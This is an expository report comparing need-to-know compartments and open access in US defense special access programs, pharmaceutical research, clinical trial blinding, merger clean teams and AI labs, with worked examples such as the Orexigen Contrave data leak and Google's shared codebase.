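# Need-to-know compartments versus open research culture in defense, pharmaceutical companies and AI labs

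## What compartments are and what open access means

Need-to-know is the rule that people get information only if their work requires it, however much the organization trusts them. Organizations usually enforce the rule with compartments, which are bodies of information that each have their own list of people allowed to see them. Defense agencies rely on both, and drug companies and frontier AI labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models) have their own versions. Open access is the opposite arrangement, in which staff can read most of what their colleagues write, test and discover, whether or not their current task requires it.

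Compartments protect secrets by limiting who learns them, since people sell secrets, lose laptops and talk carelessly. But researchers often cannot tell in advance which of their colleagues' results will matter, so requiring them to prove need before they see anything will keep some of the most useful material from them.

### Secrecy toward outsiders and secrecy among colleagues

External secrecy keeps information from the public, competitors and foreign governments, while internal secrecy keeps it from people within the same organization. They often go together, but neither implies the other. For example, a lab that publishes nothing but lets every employee read everything has no compartments. The dispute between compartments and open research culture is almost entirely about internal secrecy.

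A project silo is a company team whose data and plans are closed to colleagues on other projects. Apple is a familiar example. In *The Secrets Apple Keeps* (2012), Adam Lashinsky described what employees saw when a sensitive project began. Carpenters put up new walls, clear windows turned frosted, and badges that used to open an area stopped working there. Staff outside the project could tell only that something was under way. In a talk a few months later, which Stanford eCorner published as *Keeping Company Secrets* (2012), Lashinsky said that Apple "keeps secrets from itself". Employees often didn't see the finished version of a product they had worked on until the public did.

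The US government makes the same distinction between sharing information internally and sharing it publicly. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on classified information, opens by stating that the country's progress depends on information flowing freely, both within the government and to the public. It also tells agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to the people who qualify for it, so the argument is over who qualifies.

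### Clearance, need-to-know and the list

Three gates stand between a US official and a closely held secret, and everyday speech tends to fold them into one.

A security clearance is an agency's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough for secrets up to a given level (confidential, secret or top secret). Investigators look at such things as debts, drug use and foreign ties. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a clearance makes a person eligible for access but does not by itself grant any. According to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office of the US intelligence director, 4,243,937 people were eligible on October 1, 2019. Agencies had briefed 2,949,756 of them into access. The remaining 1,294,181, about three in ten, would see nothing classified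 until a need arose. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues note in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026) that someone who moves to a job without classified work may keep their eligibility for a set period while the clearance itself goes inactive.

Need-to-know limits people with clearances to the information their jobs require. Under Obama's order, a cleared person must need "specific classified information" to carry out an authorized government function. Without this separate test, each of the 1,384,060 people in ODNI's count who were eligible at the top-secret level could read every top-secret document in the government. Individuals do much of the enforcement. A government briefing pamphlet, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, makes whoever holds a classified document responsible for checking a colleague's identity, clearance and need before handing it over. Congress and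 the executive branch disagree about who judges a congressional staff member's need. Congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office concerned, while the executive branch reserves it for the agency that produced the information, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the watchdog group POGO.

Exceptions to each requirement show that clearance and need-to-know are separate. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are still subject to need-to-know. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for former presidents and some historical researchers, provided the agencies take steps to protect the information.

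A compartment restricts information to people on a list. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a "nonhierarchical grouping" that controls access more finely than classification levels can. A person cleared for a high level is eligible for the levels below it, but compartments are not ranked, so being on the list for one satellite doesn't give a person access to the compartment for another satellite or for a submarine. US intelligence agencies keep material about their sources and methods in compartments called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the Defense Department runs special access programs, which add restrictions beyond the normal ones for their level. To join the list, a person must be "read in", or formally admitted, usually with a briefing and a signed agreement. An archived official *Glossary Handbook* calls this step "indoctrination".

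Need-to-know and compartments are often confused, largely because they overlap. NIST's entry for *formal access approval*, the decision that adds a person to a compartment's access list, already includes a finding that the person's duties require the information. The compartment changes when that need is judged. A security office or program manager decides once, before granting access, and keeps a standing list that others can inspect. A further check can follow after admission. POGO points out that a person with a top-secret clearance and SCI eligibility still has to show a need for the particular item. The telecommunications standards body ATIS, in its entry for *compartmented mode*, likewise describes computer systems on which every user must have clearance, formal approval and need-to-know.

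Companies have no clearance system like the government's. Their nearest equivalent is the decision to hire, which may follow a background check, and in a firm with fully open access that is the only control on who sees information. But lists of who may see particular information are common. Companies planning a merger set up clean teams, which are small, isolated groups allowed to see the other side's sensitive data. OpenAI reportedly uses the word "tenting" for limiting a project's information to staff it has read in.

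### Insiders and their reach

Compartments guard against insiders. Definitions differ on whether a person must misuse their access to count as one. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes anyone who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, such as employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff. One of the definitions in NIST's entry for *insider* covers only people who use their access in ways the organization did not approve. The broad meaning works better for judging compartments, because an organization has to decide who gets access before it knows who will misuse it. In this report, an insider is a person with authorized access who could leak, steal or sabotage. Insiders also do plenty of harm unintentionally. CISA's examples include mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor.

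The harm one insider can do depends partly on their reach, meaning the amount and variety of secret material they can open. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and 50 projects. With open access, one disloyal employee can expose all 50 projects, and each project has 1,000 people who could leak it. If compartments restrict each person to the two projects they work on, the same employee can expose only those two, and an average of 40 people know about each project. Compartments don't make employees more loyal or reduce the damage a leaker can do to their own two projects.

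The arithmetic overstates the protection compartments give, because people remember what they have read. Someone who changes both projects every year has seen ten of them after five years, which is a good reason to count former access, as CISA does. The arithmetic also understates the protection, because secrets can reveal more together than separately. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. An insider who sees two projects out of 50 may therefore learn less than 4% of what someone with access to all 50 would.

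Software can also give people access to more information without anyone changing the access list. An AI assistant trained on all of an agency's files might give each analyst nearly as much access as all the analysts combined. Fortune (2026) raised this concern after a report that the Pentagon was discussing whether to train language models on secret data.

### Files, machines and ideas

What an AI lab has to protect comes in forms that behave quite differently, and three pieces of vocabulary help here.

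A codebase is the code that a company's software is built from. When it is shared, an engineer fixing a slow data loader can also open the folder where another team keeps an unreleased training method. A computing cluster is a large group of machines linked so that they can work on one job. If all users can see its job queue, a researcher starting a small test can see that another team has reserved half the machines for a month, and can guess that a big model is coming. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

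A lab can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the file. An algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train, is much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, that one insight may exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk, so securing only one of them leaves the insight exposed through the other two.

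How easily an insight leaks also depends on its size. Some insights are engineering systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

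Ideas also have to be shared to be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that many techniques must be shared with engineers and IT staff before anyone can apply them, and that improvements to training often need broad access within research teams. Each extra person raises the risk of a leak. I think this is a bigger problem for need-to-know than the access rules suggest, because the people who really need to know about an important training method may include most of the technical staff, and a compartment that includes most of the staff protects very little.

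It is still possible to protect ideas. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think practical steps can reduce the risk substantially, and they make compartments the central principle of their scheme. They also expect the strictest protection to disrupt work more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights means restricting conversations and documents as well as one set of servers.

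### Two questions and not much good evidence

In the made-up lab, compartments must reduce the damage that one insider can do, because the example assumes that information stays inside its compartment. In a real organization they may not, if the access lists are far too long, a system administrator can open everything, or the secret is short enough to pass on in conversation.

Compartments can harm productivity, oversight and morale. Two teams may unknowingly solve the same problem. Managers, auditors or safety staff may miss a danger because they don't have access to the compartment that contains the relevant fact. Some researchers may dislike the restrictions enough to leave. An organization could suffer badly from one of these problems and hardly at all from another.

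Good evidence on either question is scarce. Researchers can count a leak only if investigators caught someone or the material surfaced in public. Compartments may themselves change how often that happens, because a list of 40 names gives an investigator a much better start than a list of 1,000. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of secret programs. They study the ones that governments have declassified, that journalists have exposed or that became famous, and famous programs are disproportionately triumphs and scandals.

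Comparing compartmented programs with open ones can be misleading. Under Obama's order, unless a statute requires a special access program, officials may create one only after finding that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or under exceptional threat. Such programs could therefore suffer more espionage than ordinary ones even if their compartments worked very well. Even routine figures can be unavailable to the public. For example, the public copy of ODNI's clearance report withholds the percentages of intelligence-agency clearance decisions that ended in denial or revocation.

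## How US defense programs restrict access

The US Defense Department's special access programs are secret, but most of the rules for running them are public. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department's 1997 instruction on managing the programs was too sensitive for public release. The department published the instruction's replacement in 2013.

The Department of Defense's current policy directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), limits access to the "minimum number of personnel necessary". But it also allows people with a need-to-know to see similar information in other programs, so that they can collaborate and develop new ideas.

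### Who can create a program

Obama's Executive Order 13526 names the Defense Department among the agencies that may create special access programs. Unless a statute requires the program, the department's directive calls for a finding that the information faces an exceptional threat or vulnerability and that the ordinary controls for its classification level are insufficient. A secret that foreign spies badly want should therefore stay in the ordinary system if the ordinary controls are good enough.

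The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), an instruction that carries out the directive, lays out the steps for getting special access protection. Suppose the Air Force wants this protection for a new kind of sensor it has developed. It asks the department's central office for special access programs to open a project, then has 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary controls fall short and set criteria for ending the protection. A working group from the military services and senior Pentagon offices reviews the plan.

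If the sensor resembles something the department already protects, the central office's director can add it to an existing program with the working group's agreement. If the information is "new and novel", the Deputy Secretary of Defense decides. A project that has no decision after 210 days automatically goes to termination unless an official has granted a waiver. Delay therefore makes a new program less likely, which is unusual in a bureaucracy and probably deliberate.

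The Deputy Secretary also chairs a committee that reviews the programs every year and considers whether each still needs its protection. Senior officials must make sure that programs do not duplicate or overlap one another, because hardly anyone below them can see enough programs to notice that two teams are building the same thing. The department has also tried to move some work, including space programs, out of special access, as Breaking Defense reported in *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024).

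### What Congress can see

The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its details classified. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself secret from people without access. A waived program is an unacknowledged program for which the Secretary of Defense has also waived the standard reports to Congress, after finding that they would harm national security.

Congress has about the same access to acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. Under the Department of Defense instruction, all members of the defense committees can see both types within their committee's jurisdiction. Members of the intelligence committees can see only programs the department has designated as intelligence-related. One professional staff member from each party on each committee may also have access, but members' personal staff may not. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office,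 which investigates federal spending for Congress, can get access for specific projects.

Access to waived programs is much more restricted. On each committee, only the chair, the ranking member (the senior minority-party member), the staff directors and one security manager have access, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary admits someone else. The Federation of American Scientists counted eight senior members of the defense committees who could learn of a waived program under the 2013 rules. Only the staff directors receive the written budget justifications. Most committee members may therefore vote on a budget containing programs they don't know about.

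The Department of Defense directive restricts how people inside the programs share material with Congress. Anyone with access must notify the central office when briefing a member of Congress or congressional staff, and contractors and their employees need the director's approval before providing any program material. These rules help the department track who knows what, but they also give it a good deal of control over what its overseers learn.

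### One engineer's path through a program

An engineer who specializes in heat-resistant coatings might work for an aircraft company with a contract on an unacknowledged program. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) contains most of the rules that would apply to her. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* list, which has entries as late as July 2026, still shows the manual as current.

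Before an engineer can join a special access program, her company must hold its own clearance under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rules for contractors that handle classified information, and the contract's security form must authorize special access. The engineer must be a US citizen, hold a final clearance at the program's level, and be enrolled in continuous vetting, the government's ongoing checks on people it has cleared. If her clearance or vetting falls short, her sponsors can write a letter of compelling need, which explains what she alone can contribute and why nobody else is available.

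An outside expert can get access to a secret program only if someone who already has access nominates her and writes down why she needs it. This is sensible security, since an outsider who asks to join might be a spy. But it means the program can use her expertise only if someone inside has heard of her. If the program's coatings keep failing and nobody on the team knows her work, she can't offer to help, because she doesn't know the program exists.

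The applicant also fills out a screening questionnaire, which must be less than a year old when her application goes in. A vetting official checks the file and can recommend a closer look but cannot reject her. If all her answers are "no", meaning nothing potentially troubling has turned up, the program security officer checks her need-to-know and makes a recommendation. If any answer is "yes", the government manager of the program judges her need-to-know, and the security officer consults counterintelligence staff about the risk.

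A government employee called the access approval authority makes the final decision on each nominee. This official can refuse anyone who doesn't meet the eligibility rules, hasn't been shown to need access, or poses a particular risk to the program. The official must record the reasons, and the nominator can try again with a stronger justification. The Department of Defense manual describes the review as "timely", but its nomination rules set no deadline for a decision, although the department does limit how long officials can take to decide whether a program should exist.

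If she is approved, she signs a secrecy agreement before anyone briefs her on the program. The briefing covers the program's critical information and how to protect it. She also becomes subject to random polygraph examinations on counterintelligence questions. Officials may not grant or deny access based on one of these tests alone, but if she refuses one, they must suspend her access immediately.

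The engineer's name then goes into a central database that records who has access to which program. Programs have code names and short identifiers, so staff can label a document or room without describing its subject. Some programs have a fixed number of places, called billets, each tied to an organization and a job. If every billet is full, the engineer may have to wait even if everyone agrees she needs access. Security and computer support staff also take up billets, which leaves fewer for engineers and managers. Someone with two relevant jobs, such as a reserve officer who also works for a contractor, takes two billets.

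The program security officer is a government security professional who oversees the program's day-to-day protection, which includes checking that facilities are inspected, following up on problems and supervising the company's own security officer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has overseen security at many contractors' sites. By July 2029, that job will pass to the part of the department responsible for each program. Fewer outsiders will then need access, but the programs will lose an inspector from outside their chain of command.

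The engineer can normally discuss or handle program information only in an approved facility. If several programs share the facility and not everyone has access to all of them, it must have separate areas with controls on sight, sound and entry. Engineers on different programs could therefore work near each other for years without learning what the others do.

People with access must report personal foreign travel at least 30 days ahead, and the Department of Defense manual counts a visit to a foreign embassy in the United States as foreign travel. They must also confirm or redo their questionnaire every year. Those away for more than 180 days, including on medical or parental leave, normally lose access unless they still need it or get a written exception.

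When someone no longer needs access to a program, a security officer debriefs her and tells her what she can put on her résumé. She must return all program material. The secrecy agreement stays in force unless the government releases her in writing.

### How much one approval opens

The Department of Defense instruction arranges special access programs in tiers, with umbrellas that group related work at the top, compartments below them, and sub-compartments below those. People with access to one tier automatically get access to everything beneath it, unless the central office's director makes an exception.

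Suppose an umbrella covers five compartments, each with four sub-compartments. An engineer might have access to one of the 20 sub-compartments, while a manager with access to the umbrella can see all 20. The manager might need that access to notice when two teams are duplicating work or when one team's result would solve another's problem. But a disloyal manager could do far more damage than a disloyal engineer. Each year, the Deputy Secretary considers a list of positions whose holders can see all of the department's special access programs.

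The department has tried to reduce the drawbacks of narrow access by dividing programs into two sharing categories. Joint Force Integration programs are meant for wider use across the military. Officials judging someone's need-to-know for these programs must consider whether the person could help separate but related programs collaborate and innovate. Strategic Enabler programs cover capabilities that need tighter limits, and officials cannot consider that potential. Officials can also delegate approval power for Joint Force Integration programs to the lowest practical level, while senior special access offices or the program manager keep it for Strategic Enabler programs.

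This looser standard is the clearest sign in the rules that the department thinks strict need-to-know can be too restrictive. It lets officials admit someone who might help a neighboring project, though it makes access lists longer. The rules don't show how often officials use this freedom. An official who admits an extra engineer may be blamed for a leak, but will rarely be blamed if keeping the engineer out means a useful idea is missed.

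Outsiders also cannot work out from these documents how much an average insider can access. The directive and the instruction do not give the number of programs, the number of people with access to them or the cost of protecting them. The department should have much of the information needed for these counts, since it keeps access records in one database and its central office must report every year on approved facilities.

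### Sensitive compartmented information and secure rooms

Special access programs work much like sensitive compartmented information (SCI), but they mostly cover military technology, capabilities and operations rather than intelligence sources and methods. An engineer designing an aircraft to evade foreign radar might need separate access to both, because the aircraft's design could be in a special access program and the intelligence about the radar could be in an SCI compartment.

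The intelligence agencies also have controlled access programs, which the Federation of American Scientists says serve a similar function to the Defense Department's special access programs. There are enough of both kinds that a Pentagon office is responsible for keeping their names and abbreviations from clashing.

People use SCI in an approved room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its related specifications set the construction standards, which the Department of Defense manual also applies to special access facilities. Before construction or a major change, an official must review the plans, and a specialist must check whether equipment inside could emit signals that an eavesdropper could detect. Officials inspect the finished space before approving it and then at least every three years. These checks add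 work whenever a team needs a new place to meet. A temporary facility can normally stay open for only 12 months.

SCIFs and special access facilities follow the same standards, so the department has begun to let programs share them. If the office responsible for a program approves, people can discuss the program in a private office or conference room inside a SCIF. Everyone in the room must have access to the program, and at least one person must also have access to the SCI compartments in use there. Anyone without that SCI access needs an escort. Staff cannot print or store program documents in the SCIF unless it is also approved as a special access facility. Sharing saves the expense of a second secure room, but organizing a conversation can still involve checking everyone against two access lists.

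## How drug companies restrict access: project silos, blinded trials and clean teams

Drug companies have no single rulebook for access like the Defense Department's, and they restrict information for different reasons at different times. In early research, project silos help keep promising molecules from competitors. During a clinical trial, blinding hides the results from nearly everyone, including the company's own executives, so that their hopes can't distort the outcome. During a merger, clean teams stop two companies that still compete from learning each other's prices and plans.

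### Project silos in drug discovery

A discovery project often starts with a target, a molecule in the body that a drug might act on. Chemists design and make compounds, and biologists test what each one does in experiments called assays. A competitor that obtained the target list, the compounds' structures and the assay data could skip years of failed attempts.

A company can divide this information by job as well as by project. Chemists need the structures of the compounds they are improving. A biologist running a routine assay may need only a labeled vial. An executive choosing between projects needs the list of targets but rarely the structure of a particular compound.

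Drug companies give each new compound a code and keep its structure in a registry. Merck, for example, used the code MK-3475 for the cancer drug it now sells as Keytruda. Staff can label a vial or slide with the code without revealing the structure, and an outside laboratory can test the compound without learning what it is. Defense programs use code names in much the same way. The codes protect little if everyone in the company can search the registry.

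Electronic laboratory notebooks can enforce the boundaries between projects. An administrator can restrict a project's pages to its members, and the software can record who opens them. The same software can let every scientist search every experiment, so the company still has to decide how much to share.

Closed records can waste a lot of work. Suppose one team learns that a chemical group damages the liver. If a team working on another disease can't see that result, it may spend months designing the same group into its own compounds. Certara's *Data Flow in the DMTA Cycle* describes companies in which the design history of dozens of projects is practically invisible to current teams. A contract laboratory may also spend extra days making a compound because nobody told it that the company no longer considers that compound a priority.

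Many silos form by accident. Optibrium's *What's the impact of information silos in drug discovery* attributes them more to technology than to physical separation, since one team's modeling software is often on a different platform from another team's assay data. Silos also become more common as a company adds staff, specialties and departments. According to In Vivo's *De-Siloing Data Is Key To Accelerated Innovation In Life Sciences*, some have existed for decades. Certara and Optibrium sell research software, so they have a commercial reason to make silos sound expensive, but the problem they describe is plausible.

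An accidental silo slows colleagues down about as much as a deliberate one, but it may protect secrets less well. If nobody manages the access list, a dishonest employee may only have to ask a friend for a copy. Insiders have already stolen research secrets from drug companies.

### Who can see a trial's results

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. If the trial is blinded, the patients and their doctors don't know who is getting which. The staff of the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) usually don't know either.

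Someone has to compare the groups while the trial is running, because the drug might be killing people. But the people running the trial shouldn't see the comparison, because they might respond in ways that could make the drug look better than it is. Doctors who hear that the drug is working might start enrolling different kinds of patients. A company that sees good results for strokes and poor ones for heart attacks might make strokes the trial's main measure.

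The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies, have written much of the guidance on who can see a trial's interim results. Under ICH's statistical guideline, E9, which FDA published in 1998, everyone conducting a trial should stay blind to interim comparisons, except the people who carry out the analysis. Doctors at trial sites should learn only whether the trial will continue, stop or change.

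A data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts that includes clinicians and a biostatistician, usually reviews a trial's interim data. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) limits unblinded interim data to the committee and the statisticians who prepare its analyses. This guidance is a draft and isn't in effect, as the trial-services company Advarra points out in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. But the 2006 document the draft would replace, FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors*, has much the same limit. FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent, though it strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm.

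Committee meetings often begin with an open session, which the sponsor can attend, on matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. Everyone then leaves except the committee and the statistician who prepared the comparison. Afterward, the sponsor may receive a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed.

The statistician who prepares the comparison is separate from the one who votes on the committee, and FDA prefers that the preparer come from outside the sponsor. The agency knew of several cases in which statisticians who had seen interim data sat in meetings about changing a trial's size, entry criteria or main measures. Even if they kept quiet about the data, a smile or a nervous look could give the result away. But according to the FDA draft, the statistician also needs to know the trial's details very well, which is harder for an outsider.

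Replacing the names of the treatments with "A" and "B" doesn't reliably hide which group got the drug, because a reader can often guess if, say, group A has had twice as many heart attacks as group B. FDA treats any comparison by group as unblinded. In 2006, it recommended using codes for the treatments in the committee's reports, in case someone misplaced a report, and giving members the key separately. The committee needs to know which group is which to weigh the drug's benefits against its harms.

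Other people get narrower views. The table combines the FDA draft with E6, the guideline on good clinical practice from ICH.

| Role | What they can see during the trial |
|---|---|
| Monitoring committee and its independent statistician | Safety and effectiveness results for each group |
| Separate safety reviewers, if the sponsor uses them | Unblinded data on harms, but no effectiveness results |
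| Experts who judge whether an event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition | The patient's outcome, but not the treatment |
| Steering committee and the sponsor's trial staff | Totals for all patients combined |
| Doctor at a trial site | Their own patients' data, plus one patient's treatment in an emergency |

In E6, ICH also tells sponsors to document who was unblinded, when and why. Sponsors should match each person's computer access to their duties and revoke it once the person no longer needs it.

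A sponsor may want to see interim results before the trial ends, perhaps to decide whether to build a factory. FDA discourages this but describes a less risky way to do it, in which the sponsor submits a written question, preferably one with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the trial's chance of success is above a certain level. Only people with a critical need-to-know see the reply, and they should then stay out of running the trial. Ordinary need-to-know rules limit who can open a file, and this method also limits what those people learn to a single answer.

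In a blinded trial, the overseers see the results and the managers don't. This is nearly the reverse of a waived defense program, which is hidden from most of Congress. Restricting access therefore doesn't have to weaken oversight, as long as the overseers have access. Their power is still limited, because their committee only makes recommendations and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial.

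### What happened when Orexigen shared early results

Orexigen's trial of the obesity drug Contrave shows why regulators care about early results. The FDA wanted to know whether the drug caused heart attacks and strokes. According to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust*, the trial was to assign about 9,000 patients to Contrave or a placebo. Once a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and similar events had occurred, the monitoring committee would check whether Contrave at least doubled the risk. If Contrave didn't, the committee would pass the data to a few people at Orexigen and its marketing partner, Takeda.

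The drug passed the check, and FDA approved it in September 2014. But according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*, the agency found that Orexigen had broken its data access agreement by showing the results to a wide group of its own staff and to outside business partners. FDA no longer trusted the trial enough to use it for the next question, whether Contrave raised the risk by as much as 40%, so Orexigen would have to run a new trial.

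The results became public in March 2015 through a patent on the drug. BioSpace's *Orexigen’s Failure to Keep a Lid on it* reports 35 major cardiac events among patients on Contrave, 41% fewer than the 59 among those on placebo. Orexigen's shares rose 32% in a day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*.

By the trial's halfway point the apparent benefit had shrunk, with 90 events on Contrave and 102 on placebo, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). The difference was no longer statistically significant. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo in the second quarter of the data, so the early advantage was probably luck. Orexigen's shares fell 14%, and the company said the trial would end.

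This leak did harm because Orexigen's own staff and partners learned a true but unreliable number too early, not because a competitor stole it. A company would need to blind its trials even if it trusted every employee completely.

### Why merging companies need clean teams

Companies that plan to merge need to learn a lot about each other, but they remain competitors until the deal closes. If they swap prices and plans, they can stop competing without making an explicit agreement. A drug company that learns its rival's cancer drug is two years late might delay its own expensive trial or plan a higher price. If the merger falls through, both companies still have the information.

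Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) illustrated these risks in 2018 with past cases. In one, the chief executives of two hair-transplant companies had repeatedly exchanged details of future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The agency didn't challenge their merger, but it charged one company over the exchange. JD Supra, a legal publisher, identifies that company as Bosley and dates the case to 2013.

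Taking control of the other company too early is a related offense called gun jumping. FTC staff cite a 2002 case against the software company Computer Associates, whose merger agreement required the company it was buying to get approval for discounts above 20%. The Justice Department's settlement included $638,000 in civil penalties. Gun jumping can involve sharing secrets, but it usually also involves coordinating business decisions before the deal closes.

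A clean team lets a few people study the sensitive material for everyone else. FTC staff recommend keeping out anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) also advises excluding people who work in sales or choose customers. Outside lawyers should vet every member, including those who join later, and companies can use consultants for some or all of the work.

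The clean team can share its conclusions only after removing the details. Its reports should combine figures and hide names, and lawyers should check them before executives see them. Jones Day (2018) also recommends that antitrust lawyers redact them where necessary. FTC staff suggest blocking downloads from the shared document store and checking whether a reader could work out a secret by combining documents that look harmless separately.

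### Two companies with overlapping cancer drugs

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, plan to merge, and each is testing a pill for the same kind of lung cancer. Their executives want to know whether the combined company should keep both programs. Their lawyers set up a team of two outside cancer specialists, two outside accountants, and one research manager from each company. Both managers work on heart disease and have no role in pricing or strategy.

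The companies give the team their trial designs, recruitment figures, budgets, launch dates and expected prices. The team finds that the drugs would suit mostly the same patients and reach the market within a year of each other. The merged company could therefore drop one program and save most of its cost.

Combining the two companies' budgets does little to hide either one. If Alder plans to spend $300 million and Birch $200 million, anyone who knows Alder's budget can subtract it from the $500 million total to get Birch's. The team therefore reports the saving as a broad range across all cancer research. The lawyers check the report before the executives get it.

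The clean team still can't find out which drug works better, because both trials are blinded and neither company has the interim results to share. It can compare the two companies' plans, but the companies' executives may have to commit to the merger before anyone outside the monitoring committees knows whether either drug works.

If the deal fails, everyone who received confidential information must follow the destruction rules in their agreements. FTC staff also suggest requiring bidders to destroy their own analyses of the data. The two research managers will still remember what they learned. Birch's launch date is of little use to Alder if its manager goes back to heart disease, but she could use it in planning meetings if Alder moves her to lung cancer a month later.

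The FTC guidance doesn't cover what clean team members can do after a failed deal, so the companies can set a cooling-off period, such as a year in which members cannot work on competing products. This makes the best-qualified employees the hardest to assign to the team, because a lung cancer specialist, for example, would have to stop working on lung cancer if the deal failed. Consultants and recent retirees are often easier choices, even if they know less about the programs.

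### Secrets with an expiry date

Drug companies eventually publish much of what they hide. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it, and patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. The company can then sue competitors that copy the compound, so it no longer needs to hide the structure. A company that waits too long to file risks a competitor filing first, but a patent's term is normally 20 years from filing, so filing too early uses up part of it while the drug is still in trials.

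Once a trial is unblinded and analyzed, ICH expects sponsors to make the results public in most cases and to tell doctors which treatment their patients received. Orexigen's mistake was partly one of timing, since its patent disclosed results that should have stayed confidential until the trial was over. Publishing may also help a company's own research, and economists have tested this link statistically.

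AI labs can't rely on patents as much as drug companies can. A chemist can test a competitor's pill for a patented compound, but a rival AI lab could use a patented training method on its own servers for years without the patent's owner finding out. This gives AI labs a stronger reason to keep their methods secret.

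## What AI lab staff can see, and how access has narrowed

Many AI researchers came from universities, where scientists build careers by publishing methods in enough detail for rivals to repeat them. The companies that hired them at first had little reason to stop this sharing and let it continue. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer in 2017. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "everything was published" until a couple of years earlier. By then, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances.

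Current and former Google DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that they could not publish some papers or had to delay them. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarizes that report, says the company blocks papers that would reveal secrets about Gemini, its main AI model. These rules keep secrets from outsiders but don't restrict what colleagues can see. DeepMind might gain more from internal openness than before, because only colleagues can check unpublished results.

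### Google's shared code

Researchers also learned to expect broad access from the software companies that employed them. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) described a codebase used by 95% of Google's software developers, more than 25,000 people. Every full-time Google engineer could see over 99% of its files. Google kept tighter control of the rest, which could include important configuration files and business-critical algorithms.

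Google may have been less open than the 99% figure suggests. The repository held about a billion files, so several million could have been restricted, and Google presumably restricted the ones a competitor would most want. Engineers could also read far more than they could change, because each directory had owners who decided whether to accept other people's edits. Google logged who read and wrote files. If someone added a sensitive file by mistake, administrators could delete it and look up who had opened it.

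Google's compiler team, which works on the software that turns programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, used this access to improve code across the company. When the team learned of a kind of bug, it could search the whole repository for other examples and fix them without asking each project to look. It could also tune settings for everyone at once. Between 2014 and 2015, the processor time that Google's Java programs spent clearing unused memory fell by more than half, partly because of this central work.

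Openness also caused problems. Some teams stopped documenting their code because they expected colleagues to read it. Colleagues then built on details that the team had never meant to support, which made those details hard to change. In 2011, Google began making new software interfaces private by default, so a team had to choose to offer its code to others. This limited what other teams could build on, but they could still read the code.

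Potvin and Levenberg think a single repository would work badly in a company that hides large parts of its code from some groups. They were describing their own employer, though, and had no version of Google with a divided codebase to compare it with. Their account is good evidence that tens of thousands of people can work productively in one open codebase, but much weaker evidence of how much Google would have lost by dividing it.

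### What researchers learn from logs and failed runs

For an AI researcher, the code is often less useful than the record of what happened when someone ran it. An experiment log lists a training run's settings and data and tracks the model's errors over time. Suppose a model improves for three days and then suddenly gets worse. A researcher who can search her colleagues' logs may find that another team's model failed in the same way because of a batch of garbled text, which she can remove that afternoon. Without the logs, she may spend a week looking for a flaw in her own method.

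Failed runs are particularly worth sharing because researchers rarely publish them, and repeating one can be expensive. Running 1,000 chips for a week takes 168,000 chip-hours, which would cost $336,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If two more teams make the same mistake, the lab wastes another $672,000 and two weeks of work. Need-to-know rules make such repeats hard to prevent, because a researcher can't say which log she needs until she has found it.

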